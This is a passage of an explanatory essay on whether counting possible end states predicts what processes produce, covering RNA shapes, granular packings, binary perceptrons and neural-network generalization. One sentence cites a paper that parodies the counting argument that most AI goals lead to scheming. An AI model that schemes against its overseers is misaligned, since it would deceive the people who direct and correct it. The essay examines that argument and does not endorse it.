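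The roughly 10^12 sequences of 20 nucleotides fold into 11,218 shapes, excluding chains with no base pairs. The number of sequences per shape varies by more than ten orders of magnitude, and 5% of the shapes account for 58% of all sequences. Treating all sequences as equally likely therefore gives very different predictions from treating all shapes as equally likely.

Dingle and colleagues compared both predictions with natural RNA. They took molecules with 20 to 126 nucleotides from a database of non-coding RNA, which functions in the cell without encoding a protein. They predicted each molecule's shape and estimated how many sequences fold into it. The estimates closely matched those for random sequences and were far from those for random shapes.

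RNA with 55 nucleotides has about 4 × 10^12 possible shapes. The most common 0.1% of these shapes account for about 75% of all sequences and about 75% of the natural molecules. These shapes are therefore about 750 times as common among natural molecules as we would expect if every shape were equally likely, but about as common as we would expect if every sequence were equally likely.

The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself, has three *stacks*, or unbroken runs of paired nucleotides. That is close to the most likely number for a random sequence of this length, whereas a random shape would have about ten.

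In 2015 the comparison still depended on estimates of how many sequences fold into each shape. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace of All Possible Shapes*, tested the idea more directly. They grouped shapes that differ only in small details, so that shapes recurred often enough to count. For each of six sequence lengths, they folded one to five million random sequences and compared each shape's frequency among these with its frequency in RNAcentral, a large database of natural RNA.

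| Length | Possible shapes | Shapes in the database | Of these, found by random sampling | Correlation of log frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 10^4 | 18 | 18 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 10^7 | 63 | 63 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 10^6 | 16 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 10^8 | 25 | 24 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10^9 | 35 | 35 | 0.95 |
| 126 | 10^12 | 68 | 68 | 0.92 |

Random sampling found 224 of the 225 natural shapes. At length 126, it used a million sequences out of about 7 × 10^75 possible ones. The numbers of possible shapes are rough estimates, and the shapes are grouped more coarsely from length 70 upwards.

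### Common shapes arrive first

These predictions ignore natural selection, so their success needs an explanation. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, had already proposed one, using a model in which N individuals each have a sequence of L letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ per generation. Suppose that everyone has the same shape, and that a mutation produces some new shape with probability φ. The expected wait for the new shape follows in three steps:

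1. The population produces about NLμ mutations per generation.
2. About NLμφ of these mutations produce the new shape.
3. The median wait is therefore about ln 2/(NLμφ) generations.

In a population of 100 sequences, each 20 letters long, with a mutation rate of 10^−5, a shape that one mutation in a million produces (φ = 10^−6) would take about 35 million generations to appear. In simulations with these settings, the waits were about 14 times longer than this estimate, because a small population contains few different sequences and similar sequences have similar neighbours. The waits were still roughly inversely proportional to φ, which was roughly proportional to the share of all sequences that fold into the shape. The most common shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes that were one mutation away had not appeared.

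A common shape can therefore take over a population instead of a fitter but rarer one. In another simulation, with 1,000 individuals and two improved shapes, mutations produced one about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Selection can act only on shapes that have appeared, and a common shape often spreads through the population before a rare one appears.

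This also explains why the RNA count succeeds where Eden's fails, although both weight every sequence equally. Eden used his count to predict whether evolution would find working proteins, and selection strongly favours sequences that work. The RNA count predicts which shape a working molecule will have. Dingle and colleagues suggest that many shapes are good enough for most purposes, so selection does little to favour the rare ones and mainly refines the sequence.

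### Objections and newer tests

The RNA results could partly reflect what researchers choose to study. In the 2021 comparison, the shape of transfer RNA, which helps cells build proteins, was more common in the database than predicted. Dingle and colleagues attribute this to scientific interest in the molecule, but they consider such biases too small on average to explain the match. The database also contains many molecules that share a common ancestor. The team removed exact duplicates but not close relatives, so a shape's frequency partly depends on how many relatives each molecule has.

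The same program folded both the natural and the random sequences, so its errors could have made them look alike. Two checks make this less likely. The 2021 results were similar with a database that infers shapes by comparing related sequences. In 2015, Dingle and colleagues also examined 214 structures from experiments, and most had a number of stacks within one standard deviation of the average for random sequences.

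Natural molecules still have slightly more paired nucleotides than random ones, which suggests selection for stability. A molecule also needs more than the right shape to work. The figures from 2015 imply that about one in two billion random sequences of 55 nucleotides has a typical hammerhead's shape. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates that only one in 10^12 or 10^13 random sequences is a working hammerhead or similar ribozyme. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use sequences of different lengths, but the count clearly predicts shape much better than function.

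Biologists also disagree about how much mutation biases matter when selection is strong. Critics of related work argue that such biases may be too small to overcome differences in fitness, and some are indeed modest. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* gives the example of the genetic code, in which the DNA triplet for methionine is one mutation away from one triplet for valine, two for leucine and three for isoleucine. Differences between RNA shapes are vastly larger, which explains why evolution never finds most of the rare ones. Among the shapes it does find, the differences are only four or five orders of magnitude. Dingle and colleagues are surprised that frequencies still match so well within this group.

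Similar biases appear well beyond RNA, including in neural networks. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, studied clusters of proteins that assemble themselves. Simple, symmetrical clusters are much more common in nature than a count of possible clusters would suggest. The same happened in a model where square tiles stick together according to instructions in a genome. The explanation is that a simple shape needs fewer instructions, which leaves more of the genome free to vary, so more genomes produce it. The paper expresses this as an approximate upper limit on the probability that a random genome produces a shape p,

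P(p) ≲ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where K(p) measures how long a description the shape needs, and a and b are constants for the system. Because this is only an upper limit, complex shapes must be rare, but some simple ones can be rare too.

*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the idea to another of Dawkins's programs, which draws branching figures from a few numerical genes. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* covers molecules that switch between several shapes. In its models of RNA, tiles and proteins, some shapes are still much more common than others. Both studies concern models, so they don't establish whether counting predicts what evolution produces in nature as accurately as it does for RNA.

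## Checking whether acceptable end states are equally likely: packings and perceptrons

The RNA count works because selection does little to favour rare shapes among the molecules that do their job. Many counting arguments need a similar assumption, that when a process ends in an acceptable state, each such state is equally likely.

That assumption is stronger than necessary. If a process is equally likely to start anywhere, the probability that it ends in a set A is A's share of the total basin volume. Dividing this by A's share of the acceptable end states gives

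enrichment of A among acceptable end states = (average basin volume in A) / (average basin volume overall)

This was the factor of 3.5 from unequal basins in the earlier example with 1,000 states. A count can still be accurate when basins differ greatly in size, as long as the states in A have basins as large, on average, as the others.

### Edwards's conjecture

Sand in a jar settles into one of an enormous number of stable packings and stays there, because heat is too weak to move the grains. In the late 1980s the physicist Sam Edwards and a colleague proposed that all stable packings of the same grains in the same volume are equally likely. The logarithm of the number of packings could then play the role that entropy plays for a gas. The review *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* (2016) lists this and ergodicity as the theory's two assumptions.

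If Edwards was right, every set of stable packings has an enrichment of 1 relative to all stable packings. Liouville's theorem gives no reason to expect this, because settling grains lose energy. For almost thirty years physicists could test only the theory's consequences, because there are too many packings to list.

### Measuring a basin

Basin volumes make it possible to count packings without listing them all. If the basins of Ω packings together fill a volume V, then Ω is V divided by the average basin volume, so measuring a sample of basins is enough. Casiulis and Martiniani (2022) explain the two difficulties with this method in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*.

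One is that random points almost never land inside a shape with many dimensions. Even for a simple cube, 100 million random points in the smallest ball around it stop giving a useful estimate at about 30 dimensions. In 500 dimensions, the cube fills only about one part in 10^156 of that ball. The positions of 64 discs in a plane have 126 dimensions, not counting shifts of the whole packing, and their basins are much less regular than cubes. The method therefore explores each basin from the inside:

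1. Several random walkers start at the packing. A spring of a different stiffness ties each of them to it.
2. Whenever a walker tries a step, the program lowers the energy from the new position to see which packing it leads to. If it leads to a different one, the walker stays where it was.
3. The walker with the stiffest spring stays in a small region whose volume is known from a formula. Walkers with looser springs wander further out, and the overlap between neighbouring walkers shows how much volume each loosening adds.

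The other difficulty is that random starts find large basins more often than small ones. Suppose there are only four packings, and their basins fill 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the space. The basins that random starts hit have an average volume of 0.52, although the true average is 0.25. Averaging the inverse of the volume over the random starts corrects this exactly, because 0.7/0.7 plus three times 0.1/0.1 is 4, the number of packings. With real packings, the smallest basins are so numerous, and random starts hit each so rarely, that researchers have to fit a smooth curve to the measured volumes before making the correction. The count therefore depends partly on that curve.

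### A test with 64 discs

In *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture* (2016, published in *Nature Physics* in 2017), Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues applied this method to 64 frictionless discs in a square, each with a hard core and a soft shell. They let a fluid of hard discs mix, inflated the shells all at once, and then lowered the energy until the discs settled. They did this at eight densities, from 82.8% to 86% of the area, and measured about 365 to 770 basins at each.

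To see whether the packings were equally likely, they compared two entropies. Leaving out a term that is the same in both, these are

S_B = ln Ω and S_G = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of packing i. S_G can never exceed S_B, and the two are equal only when every packing has the same probability. In the example with four packings, S_B is ln 4, or 1.39, and S_G is 0.94. Since e^0.94 is about 2.6, the outcome is as uncertain as a choice among 2.6 equally likely packings.

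At the higher densities S_G was clearly below S_B, so Edwards's conjecture failed there. The gap narrowed as the density fell, and the curves met at about 82%. This is close to the *jamming point* for 64 discs, the density at which a packing is only just rigid. The result surprised the team, whose earlier simulations at much higher densities had shown no sign of it. It favours Edwards's conjecture, because real grains hardly compress and so are usually at the jamming point.

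Above that point, a packing's basin volume was roughly proportional to P^(−λN), where P is the pressure, N is the number of discs and λ depends on the density. If λ were 0.1, doubling the pressure would make a basin of 64 discs about 84 times smaller. Counting packings would then badly overestimate the pressure that the process produces. However, packings with the same density and pressure had basins of similar volume, so a count restricted to those packings would still work.

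The evidence for exact equality is less direct than the paper's title suggests. The lowest density at which the team measured basins was 82.8%, so the meeting point at 82% is an extrapolation. Extending the trend in λ to zero also gave 82%, but with an uncertainty of 7 percentage points, more than twice the range of densities tested. The measured λ levelled off before reaching zero, which Martiniani and colleagues attribute to the small number of discs. They support this with simulations of up to 128 discs, in which the variation in pressure grew as they would expect if λ vanished at jamming in a very large system. Those simulations did not measure basins.

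### Other tests and a problem with the optimizer

Other work on the conjecture has given mixed results. *Is there a Granular Potential?* (2022) describes exhaustive simulations of small systems of discs in which packings with the same volume were not always equally likely, and experiments on tapped packings, some with friction, in which Edwards's theory worked well. Lévay, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Interacting jammed granular systems*, simulated two connected granular systems and found that the theory described them only when they treated the pair as a single system. Casiulis and Martiniani reanalysed the data from the 64 discs and again found equality at about 82%, but note that nobody had yet checked three-dimensional packings or packings at constant pressure.

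A more serious doubt concerns how the simulated discs settle. A basin of attraction depends on the process that moves the discs, and physicists usually mean *steepest descent*, in which the discs always move straight down the energy slope in tiny steps. This is slow to simulate, so the 2016 test used FIRE, a popular optimizer that gains speed by adding momentum. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, compared FIRE with an accurate steepest-descent solver, using discs with a different force law from the 2016 test. From random starts with 64 or more discs, FIRE almost never reached the same packing as steepest descent.

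FIRE found no new packings, but it changed how often each one was reached, with a bias towards lower energies. It seemed to enlarge large basins and shrink small ones. Such an error would tend to hide equality rather than create it, so it is somewhat less likely to explain the 2016 result. Still, Suryadevara and colleagues, who include Martiniani, a co-author of the 2016 paper, list that result among those whose scope is now in question. Repeating the test with the accurate solver close to jamming would show whether the conjecture holds for steepest descent or only for FIRE.

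The comparison matters for counting arguments in general because it shows that a landscape alone does not determine how likely an optimizer is to reach each low point. Two optimizers that go downhill on the same landscape from the same start can end in different places.

### A puzzle made of signs

The probabilities of different packings can be more or less unequal. In the binary perceptron, an algorithm can find a solution almost every time but almost never find the kind that makes up nearly the whole set of solutions.

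The *binary perceptron* is a model of a single artificial neuron with n weights, each either +1 or −1. The weights must satisfy m constraints. Each constraint is a list of n random numbers. When each number is multiplied by its corresponding weight, the products must add up to at least κ√n, where κ is the *margin*. At zero margin, the sum can't be negative.

Take three weights, zero margin and these constraints:

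| Constraint | Numbers | Weights that satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.4, −0.2 | all four that begin with + |
| B | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | + + +, + + −, + − +, − + + |
| C | 0.6, −0.5, −0.4 | include + + − and + − +, but not + + + |

Constraints A and B leave three solutions: + + +, + + − and + − +. Someone could move between all three by changing one sign at a time. Constraint C removes + + +, which connected the other two. The remaining solutions differ in two signs, and changing any single sign in either breaks a constraint.

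The key quantity for large problems is the *density*, the number of constraints per weight. At zero margin, solutions almost certainly exist below a density of about 0.833 and almost certainly do not above it. Physicists predicted this value in 1989, and mathematicians have since proved it.

### Nearly all solutions are isolated

Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that at every density where solutions exist, nearly all of them are isolated, a property called *strong freezing*. For each density and margin there are positive constants c and δ such that, in a large random problem, all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within δn sign changes. This fails for a random problem with probability at most e^(−c√n). Earlier proofs covered only symmetric versions of the model, in which each sum must stay within a certain distance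 of zero.

Neighbours are so rare because changing one sign almost always breaks at least one constraint. Suppose there are 10,000 weights and 3,000 constraints at zero margin, and some fixed choice of weights satisfies all the constraints. Changing one sign shifts every sum only a little compared with its typical size of around 100, so each constraint has just a 0.64% chance of breaking. But the chance that all 3,000 still hold is 0.9936^3,000, or about 1 in 200 million. Since there are 10,000 signs to change, the chance that at least one of these changes gives another solution is at most about 1 in 20,000.

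The chance that a solution survives k sign changes falls roughly as e^(−c√(nk)). The number of ways to choose the k signs grows with k, but more slowly than the chance of survival falls, as long as k is a small enough fraction of n.

This does not yet prove the theorem, because it starts from fixed weights and considers only the problems those weights solve, which gives extra influence to problems with unusually many solutions. Gong and Li avoid this by making the number of constraints random, so that different kinds of constraint occur independently. Since adding a constraint can only remove solutions, they can then separate the total number of solutions from whether two nearby ones both remain solutions.

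Strong freezing seems to support two predictions that are wrong for a range of densities. The first is that any solution an algorithm finds will almost certainly be isolated, because almost all solutions are. The second is that efficient algorithms should fail, because nothing near an isolated solution solves the problem, so there is no obvious way to approach one gradually.

### What the algorithms find

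Li, Schramm and Zhou (2025) proved in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* that, at zero margin, an efficient algorithm succeeds up to a density of 0.1. The previous record, from 1998, was 0.005. In 2026 Jo and Lee raised the record again with an algorithm that succeeds with high probability at every density below 0.327. In simulations, belief propagation works up to about 0.74, but nobody has proved that it works up to that density.

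Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, identified solutions that such algorithms could be reaching. They proved that at low densities there is a connected cluster of solutions in which single sign changes lead from any member to any other, and some pairs of members differ in nearly all their signs. Since every member has a neighbour, Gong and Li's theorem implies that this cluster contains at most a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions.

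Abbe and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in the cluster in time proportional to n². It gives most of the weights arbitrary signs, then goes through the rest in blocks. It sets each sign in a block by a majority vote over the constraints that are furthest from being satisfied at that point.

Slack, the margin by which a solution satisfies a constraint, helps explain why solutions in large clusters differ from isolated ones. Abbe and colleagues proved that almost all solutions with some slack in every constraint lie in clusters whose width is a fixed fraction of n. A method that repeatedly improves the least-satisfied constraints tends to create this slack, whereas an isolated solution barely satisfies many of its constraints.

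### Isolated solutions are hard to find

*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that algorithms do not reliably find the isolated solutions if they are stable, meaning that their output changes only slightly when the random numbers in the constraints change slightly. The existence of a rare cluster does not prove this on its own.

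Suppose a stable algorithm reliably found isolated solutions. After a slight change to the problem, its new answer would be close to the old one and also isolated, so there would almost always be exactly one solution near the old answer. Gong and colleagues show that the number of solutions near the old answer cannot be so predictable. They conclude that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842, at any density and margin.

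A companion theorem gives a much stronger bound than 0.842 for algorithms that work well. If a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that this solution is isolated approaches 0. The theorem applies to the 1998 algorithm. Gong and colleagues expect the algorithms of Abbe and colleagues and of Li and colleagues to be stable too, but have not proved it.

Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, removed the gap for another class of algorithms. An *online* algorithm receives the numbers that belong to one weight at a time, across all the constraints, and has to fix that weight's sign before it sees the next set. It can have unlimited memory and computing time. Jo and Lee's algorithm is online, and nobody knows whether it is stable. Li and Schoenbach proved that the probability of any online algorithm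 finding an isolated solution tends to zero as n grows. Their proof works even if "isolated" means only that there is no other solution within slightly more than (log n)^4 sign changes. It runs as follows:

1. Wait until only a few weights are left, fewer than the distance that separates an isolated solution from all others. At most one way of finishing can give an isolated solution, because two such endings would be too close together. Each remaining weight therefore has a single correct sign.
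2. The remaining sets of numbers are all random draws of the same kind, so they could have arrived in any order. An algorithm that succeeds must usually give each set its correct sign even if that set comes next. So, from some point on, it might as well use one fixed rule for all the remaining weights and stop learning.
3. Under a fixed rule, the last weights add independent random amounts to each constraint's sum, and the totals follow a bell curve closely.
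4. If there is only one correct ending, changing any of its signs must break a constraint. The totals therefore have to satisfy every constraint while barely satisfying at least one. This confines them to a thin shell, and a bell curve rarely lands in a shell that thin.

The proof does not cover algorithms that look at all the numbers before choosing a sign, or that change earlier signs. Belief propagation keeps updating its estimates for all the weights, Li and colleagues' algorithm begins by optimizing over the whole problem, and gradient descent can change every weight at every step, so none of the three is online. It is still unknown whether algorithms that are neither online nor stable can find isolated solutions.

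### Is the counted property related to being easy to find?

Isolated solutions make up nearly all the acceptable end states, but their enrichment tends to 0 for a reliable stable algorithm. Solutions with neighbours make up at most e^(−c√n) of the total, and their enrichment is at least about e^(c√n). The count fails so badly because isolation, which nearly all the solutions share, makes a solution hard to find.

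Counting correctly predicts some other properties of the same solutions, such as how often the first weight is +1. Reversing the sign of the first number in every constraint turns each solution with a first weight of +1 into one with −1, and the reversed problem is just as likely as the original. Averaged over random problems, half of the solutions therefore have a first weight of +1. An algorithm that treats the two signs alike will also return +1 half of the time, even if it only visits the rare cluster. A process's preference for some acceptable states therefore undermines a count only if something connects that preference with the counted property, as pressure does for packings and slack does for perceptrons.

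Sometimes it is hard to identify how counts of minima relate to where descent stops. In spherical spin glasses, the energy is a random polynomial in many variables constrained to a sphere. In the simplest versions, descent from a random start approaches the energy where barely stable minima are most common. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, found that this fails when the polynomial mixes terms of different degrees. Descent from a start prepared at a low enough temperature then reaches lower energies, and its end point depends on its starting point. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, conjectures that, for random starts, the stopping energy depends on how the states with a given energy connect to each other, not on which minima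 are most common.

Very unequal basins also make it risky to assume that a property is unconnected to basin size. Suryadevara and colleagues found that the basin volumes of soft discs follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 3, the largest 1 in 740 basins hold about half of the total volume. With a standard deviation of 5, the largest 1 in 3.5 million do. Half of the runs then end in a tiny minority of the end states. If that minority contains only a few states, a property can be much more or less common there than among all end states, even if it has no systematic link to basin size.

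## Testing the count by random sampling: neural networks

Nobody can list all the end states of a large neural network or map their basins, but researchers can draw weights at random, keep the draws that fit the training data, and see how many of those also do well on new examples. This is the last of the five checks. It could also justify counting weight settings by volume, as Liouville's theorem does for gases but not for gradient descent.

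### The count that says networks must memorize

A counting argument predicts that a large network will memorize its training examples and fail on everything else. In four-digit addition, for example, nearly all the functions that fit the training data get almost every other sum wrong. Belrose and Pope use this example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* to parody the argument that most AI goals lead to scheming.

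Logarithms give a good estimate of the share of these functions that gets at least half of the unseen sums right. There are about 2^100,000,000 ways to choose which of the 100 million sums are right, and each of the 50 million right answers costs a factor of 19,999, the number of possible answers. The share is therefore about

2^100,000,000 / 19,999^50,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10^185,000,000

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment behind these numbers for *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network that language models use, on between 144 and 1,008 problems, and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. They measured its test cross-entropy, a penalty that is high when the network gives a low probability to the right answers on unseen problems. The penalty began to fall steeply at about 415 training problems. This could not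 happen if every function that fits the data were equally likely, because the chance of getting an unseen problem right would stay at 1 in 19,999 however many others the network had seen.

The count also implies that bigger networks should generalize worse, since they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. According to Belrose and Pope, however, wider networks usually generalize better if engineers adjust the initial weights and the step size to the width.

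One mistake is the choice of state space. Caballero and colleagues' settings imply a network with roughly 200,000 weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are fewer than 10^2,000,000 possible combinations of weight values, so the network can compute only a minute fraction of the 10^430,100,828 functions in the count. Perhaps most of the functions it can compute are good.

### Bad solutions near the good ones

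Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) showed that networks can easily represent bad solutions. As Belrose and Pope describe the experiment, the team added a term to the training loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on some held-out examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks still got nearly all their training examples right, but did no better than chance on new ones.

One of the team's figures shows the path of ordinary training through weight space on a two-class problem, with poisoned solutions scattered around it. Those solutions have test accuracies below 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passes between them and ends at 98.5%. The figure uses t-SNE to reduce a huge number of dimensions to two, which distorts distances, so it is only rough evidence of how close the poisoned solutions are to the path.

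The experiment shows that bad solutions exist, but not how common they are, because finding them took a special loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports that Huang and colleagues also found that the region of low training loss around a poisoned solution was much smaller than the region around an ordinary one. Fan and colleagues found the same with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Mislabelled examples amounting to about 3% of the training set made the region noticeably smaller, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10. So bad solutions might include many different functions but still occupy little of the weight space.

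### Counting functions and counting weights

A tiny network shows how much the two counts can differ. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and three weights, a, b and c, each −1, 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if ax + by + c is above zero, and 0 otherwise. There are 27 weight settings and 16 possible functions, because each of the four pairs of inputs can give 0 or 1.

| Function | Weight settings that compute it |
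| --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, including "1 only if both inputs are 1" | 1 each |
| Three others, including "1 if the inputs differ" | none |

The function "always 0" would have a probability of 6% if every function were equally likely, but 44% if every weight setting is equally likely.

Now suppose that the training data contain every input pair except (1, 1), and that the right output for each is 0. Two functions fit: "always 0" and "1 only if both inputs are 1". Counting functions gives each a probability of one half, so the training data provide no information about the output for (1, 1). Counting weights gives "always 0" a probability of 12/13, or 92%, because 13 weight settings fit the data and 12 of them compute it. A randomly drawn setting that fits the data will therefore probably output 0 for (1, 1), which is wrong if the true rule is "1 only if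 both inputs are 1".

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that larger networks are lopsided in the same way. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) found that the probability of getting a given function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. This relation has the same form as the limit for self-assembling protein clusters. Louis also worked on the RNA studies. Teney and colleagues (2024) found that the great majority of random weight settings give functions of a characteristic, often low, complexity.

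This evidence concerns networks before training. In 2021 Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that training adds little bias, and that it reaches a given function about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. Pakman and colleagues object that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues reported a more direct test of whether simplicity bias matters. When they changed their networks' settings so that random weights gave more "chaotic" functions, the bias weakened and the networks generalized worse.

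### Why random draws can generalize

*Guess and check* means drawing random weights until a draw happens to fit the training data. It uses no gradients, yet it generalizes well if the right function has a large enough share of the weight settings. Pakman and colleagues credit this argument to Berchenko (2024) and to Buzaglo and colleagues (2024). A simple version goes as follows:

1. Let p be the probability that one random draw computes the right function. Since the right function fits any correct training data, the draws that fit have a total probability of at least p.
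2. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than 10% of inputs. A bad function fits n independent training examples with a probability below 0.9^n.
3. On average, then, the bad share of the draws that fit is at most 0.9^n/p.

If p is one in a million, 175 examples bring the bad share below 1%. Each further tenfold drop in p requires only about 22 more examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p.

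The same formula shows the problem with counting functions. If every way of assigning answers to addition problems were equally likely, p would be 1 in 10^430,100,828. The formula would then require about 9 billion examples, although there are only 100 million different problems.

### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which says that trained networks generalize because, among the weights that fit the data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. "Volume" means probability under the distribution used to sample the weights. If the hypothesis is right, guess and check, which samples random weights until some fit the data, should generalize about as well as gradient descent.

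Pakman and colleagues think simplicity bias is the better starting point. Whether a function generalizes depends on the test examples as well as the training data, so a function that occupies a large region of weight space can generalize well on one task and poorly on another. The function "always 0", which occupies a large region in the small network, is an example. The hypothesis is still a useful, testable prediction about ordinary tasks.

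Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on small problems and found that it generalized about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein (2024) disputed this, attributing the result to how the earlier experiments had initialized the networks and normalized the loss. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

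Neither side could test problems much larger than toy ones, because guess and check is slow. Peleg and Hein used two-class problems with at most 32 training examples. If each answer were an independent random guess, fitting 32 examples would take about 4 billion draws. With ten classes and 600 examples, it would take about 10^600 draws.

### Sampling networks too rare to guess

Physicists can measure such rare sets with a method they developed to count the states of a material at each energy. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Density of states in neural networks* why they need it even for a single artificial neuron. A neuron with 100 weights, each +1 or −1, has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible settings, and visiting them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years.

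The *Wang–Landau method* estimates how many settings there are in each category without visiting them all. In Pakman and colleagues' version, a category is a pair of scores, one for the training examples and one for the test examples. The program keeps an estimate g of the number of settings in each category, which starts at 1 everywhere, and takes a random walk through the weights:

1. It proposes changing the signs of a few weights, usually between three and nine.
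2. If the change leads from a category with estimate g to one with estimate g′, the program accepts it with probability g/g′, or always if g′ is smaller than g.
3. It multiplies the estimate for the category where it now is by a factor f, which makes a return less likely.
4. Once it has visited all categories about equally often, it replaces f with its square root and continues, until f is almost exactly 1.

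Suppose one category has 1,000 times as many settings as another. A plain random walk would spend nearly all its time in the larger one. This program visits both equally often, but only once its estimate for the larger category has risen to 1,000 times its estimate for the smaller, so the ratio of the estimates gives the ratio of the sizes.

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the method on very small networks that had to tell apart two arms of a spiral, with 20 training points on each arm. Networks trained by gradient descent had test accuracies of 71% to 78%, lower than the 83% to 87% of typical solutions drawn at random at the same training loss.

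Yang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Zhang, applied a related method to larger problems. According to Pakman and colleagues, the most common test performance among solutions with low training loss often matched or exceeded that of carefully trained networks. Yang and colleagues call this the *high-entropy advantage*. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

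The advantage may extend beyond test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and then had to memorize some noisy new data. Randomly sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, fell to about 75%. Training can therefore reach networks that pass the usual test but are less robust than most others that pass it.

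### A gap that shrinks but stays open

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the evidence against the volume hypothesis came from experiments with very little data, and the evidence for it from experiments with more, so they tested a range of dataset sizes in between. They used images in ten classes from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Every weight was +1 or −1, so their base model, with 75,958 weights, had about 4 × 10^22,865 possible settings. The longest run took 645 hours.

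This table gives the test accuracy of the base model. Each figure for random sampling is the most common accuracy among networks that get every training example right.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Errors of random sampling relative to gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 times |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 times |
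| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 times |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so random draws generalize in every row of the table. This is strong evidence against the count over functions, because sampling uses no gradients. The architecture and the data are enough to produce much of the generalization.

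Gradient descent still does better than random sampling, but its lead on MNIST fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that its advantage generally diminishes as the data grow. This is true in percentage points, but on MNIST the ratio of random sampling's error to gradient descent's went up. The trend is also less steady than the base model's results suggest. The team made 12 comparisons, using three architectures, two sets of images and two forms of gradient descent. The gap shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 examples, but grew in four between 300 and 600.

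A smaller gap in accuracy does not necessarily mean that gradient descent is closer to a random draw. As the data grew, the accuracies of the sampled networks became more concentrated around their peak, so an accuracy 13 points above the peak with 600 examples may be rarer than one 30 points above it with 30 examples. The experiment cannot settle this because the team measured volumes only within a ten-point window, and gradient descent's accuracy was usually outside it. As with the binary perceptron, an algorithm can find very unusual solutions.

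The results may not carry over to ordinary networks, because those have continuous weights and gradient descent has to be adapted to train binary ones. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, a hundred times as many as the largest set used here, and it is unknown whether the gap would close at that size.

### Two theorems about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails in one setting and holds in another. Both theorems are about *matrix factorization*, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The true table has low *rank*, which means its rows are all combinations of a few independent patterns. In a table of rank one, all the rows are multiples of a single row, so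 if the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row starts with 3, the bottom row must end with 6.

The model writes the table as a product of matrices. The number of matrices is its depth d, and the size of the ones in the middle is its width k. Let L_train be the error on the measurements and L_gen the error on everything that the measurements leave open. The theorem on width states that, for any fixed error limits ε and ε′,

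P(L_gen < ε′ | L_train < ε) − P(L_gen < ε′) → 0 as k → ∞

In a very wide model, weights that fit the data are no more likely to generalize than weights drawn without looking at the data. Each entry of the product is the sum of many random terms, so the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Knowing three entries of the small table would then provide no information about the fourth.

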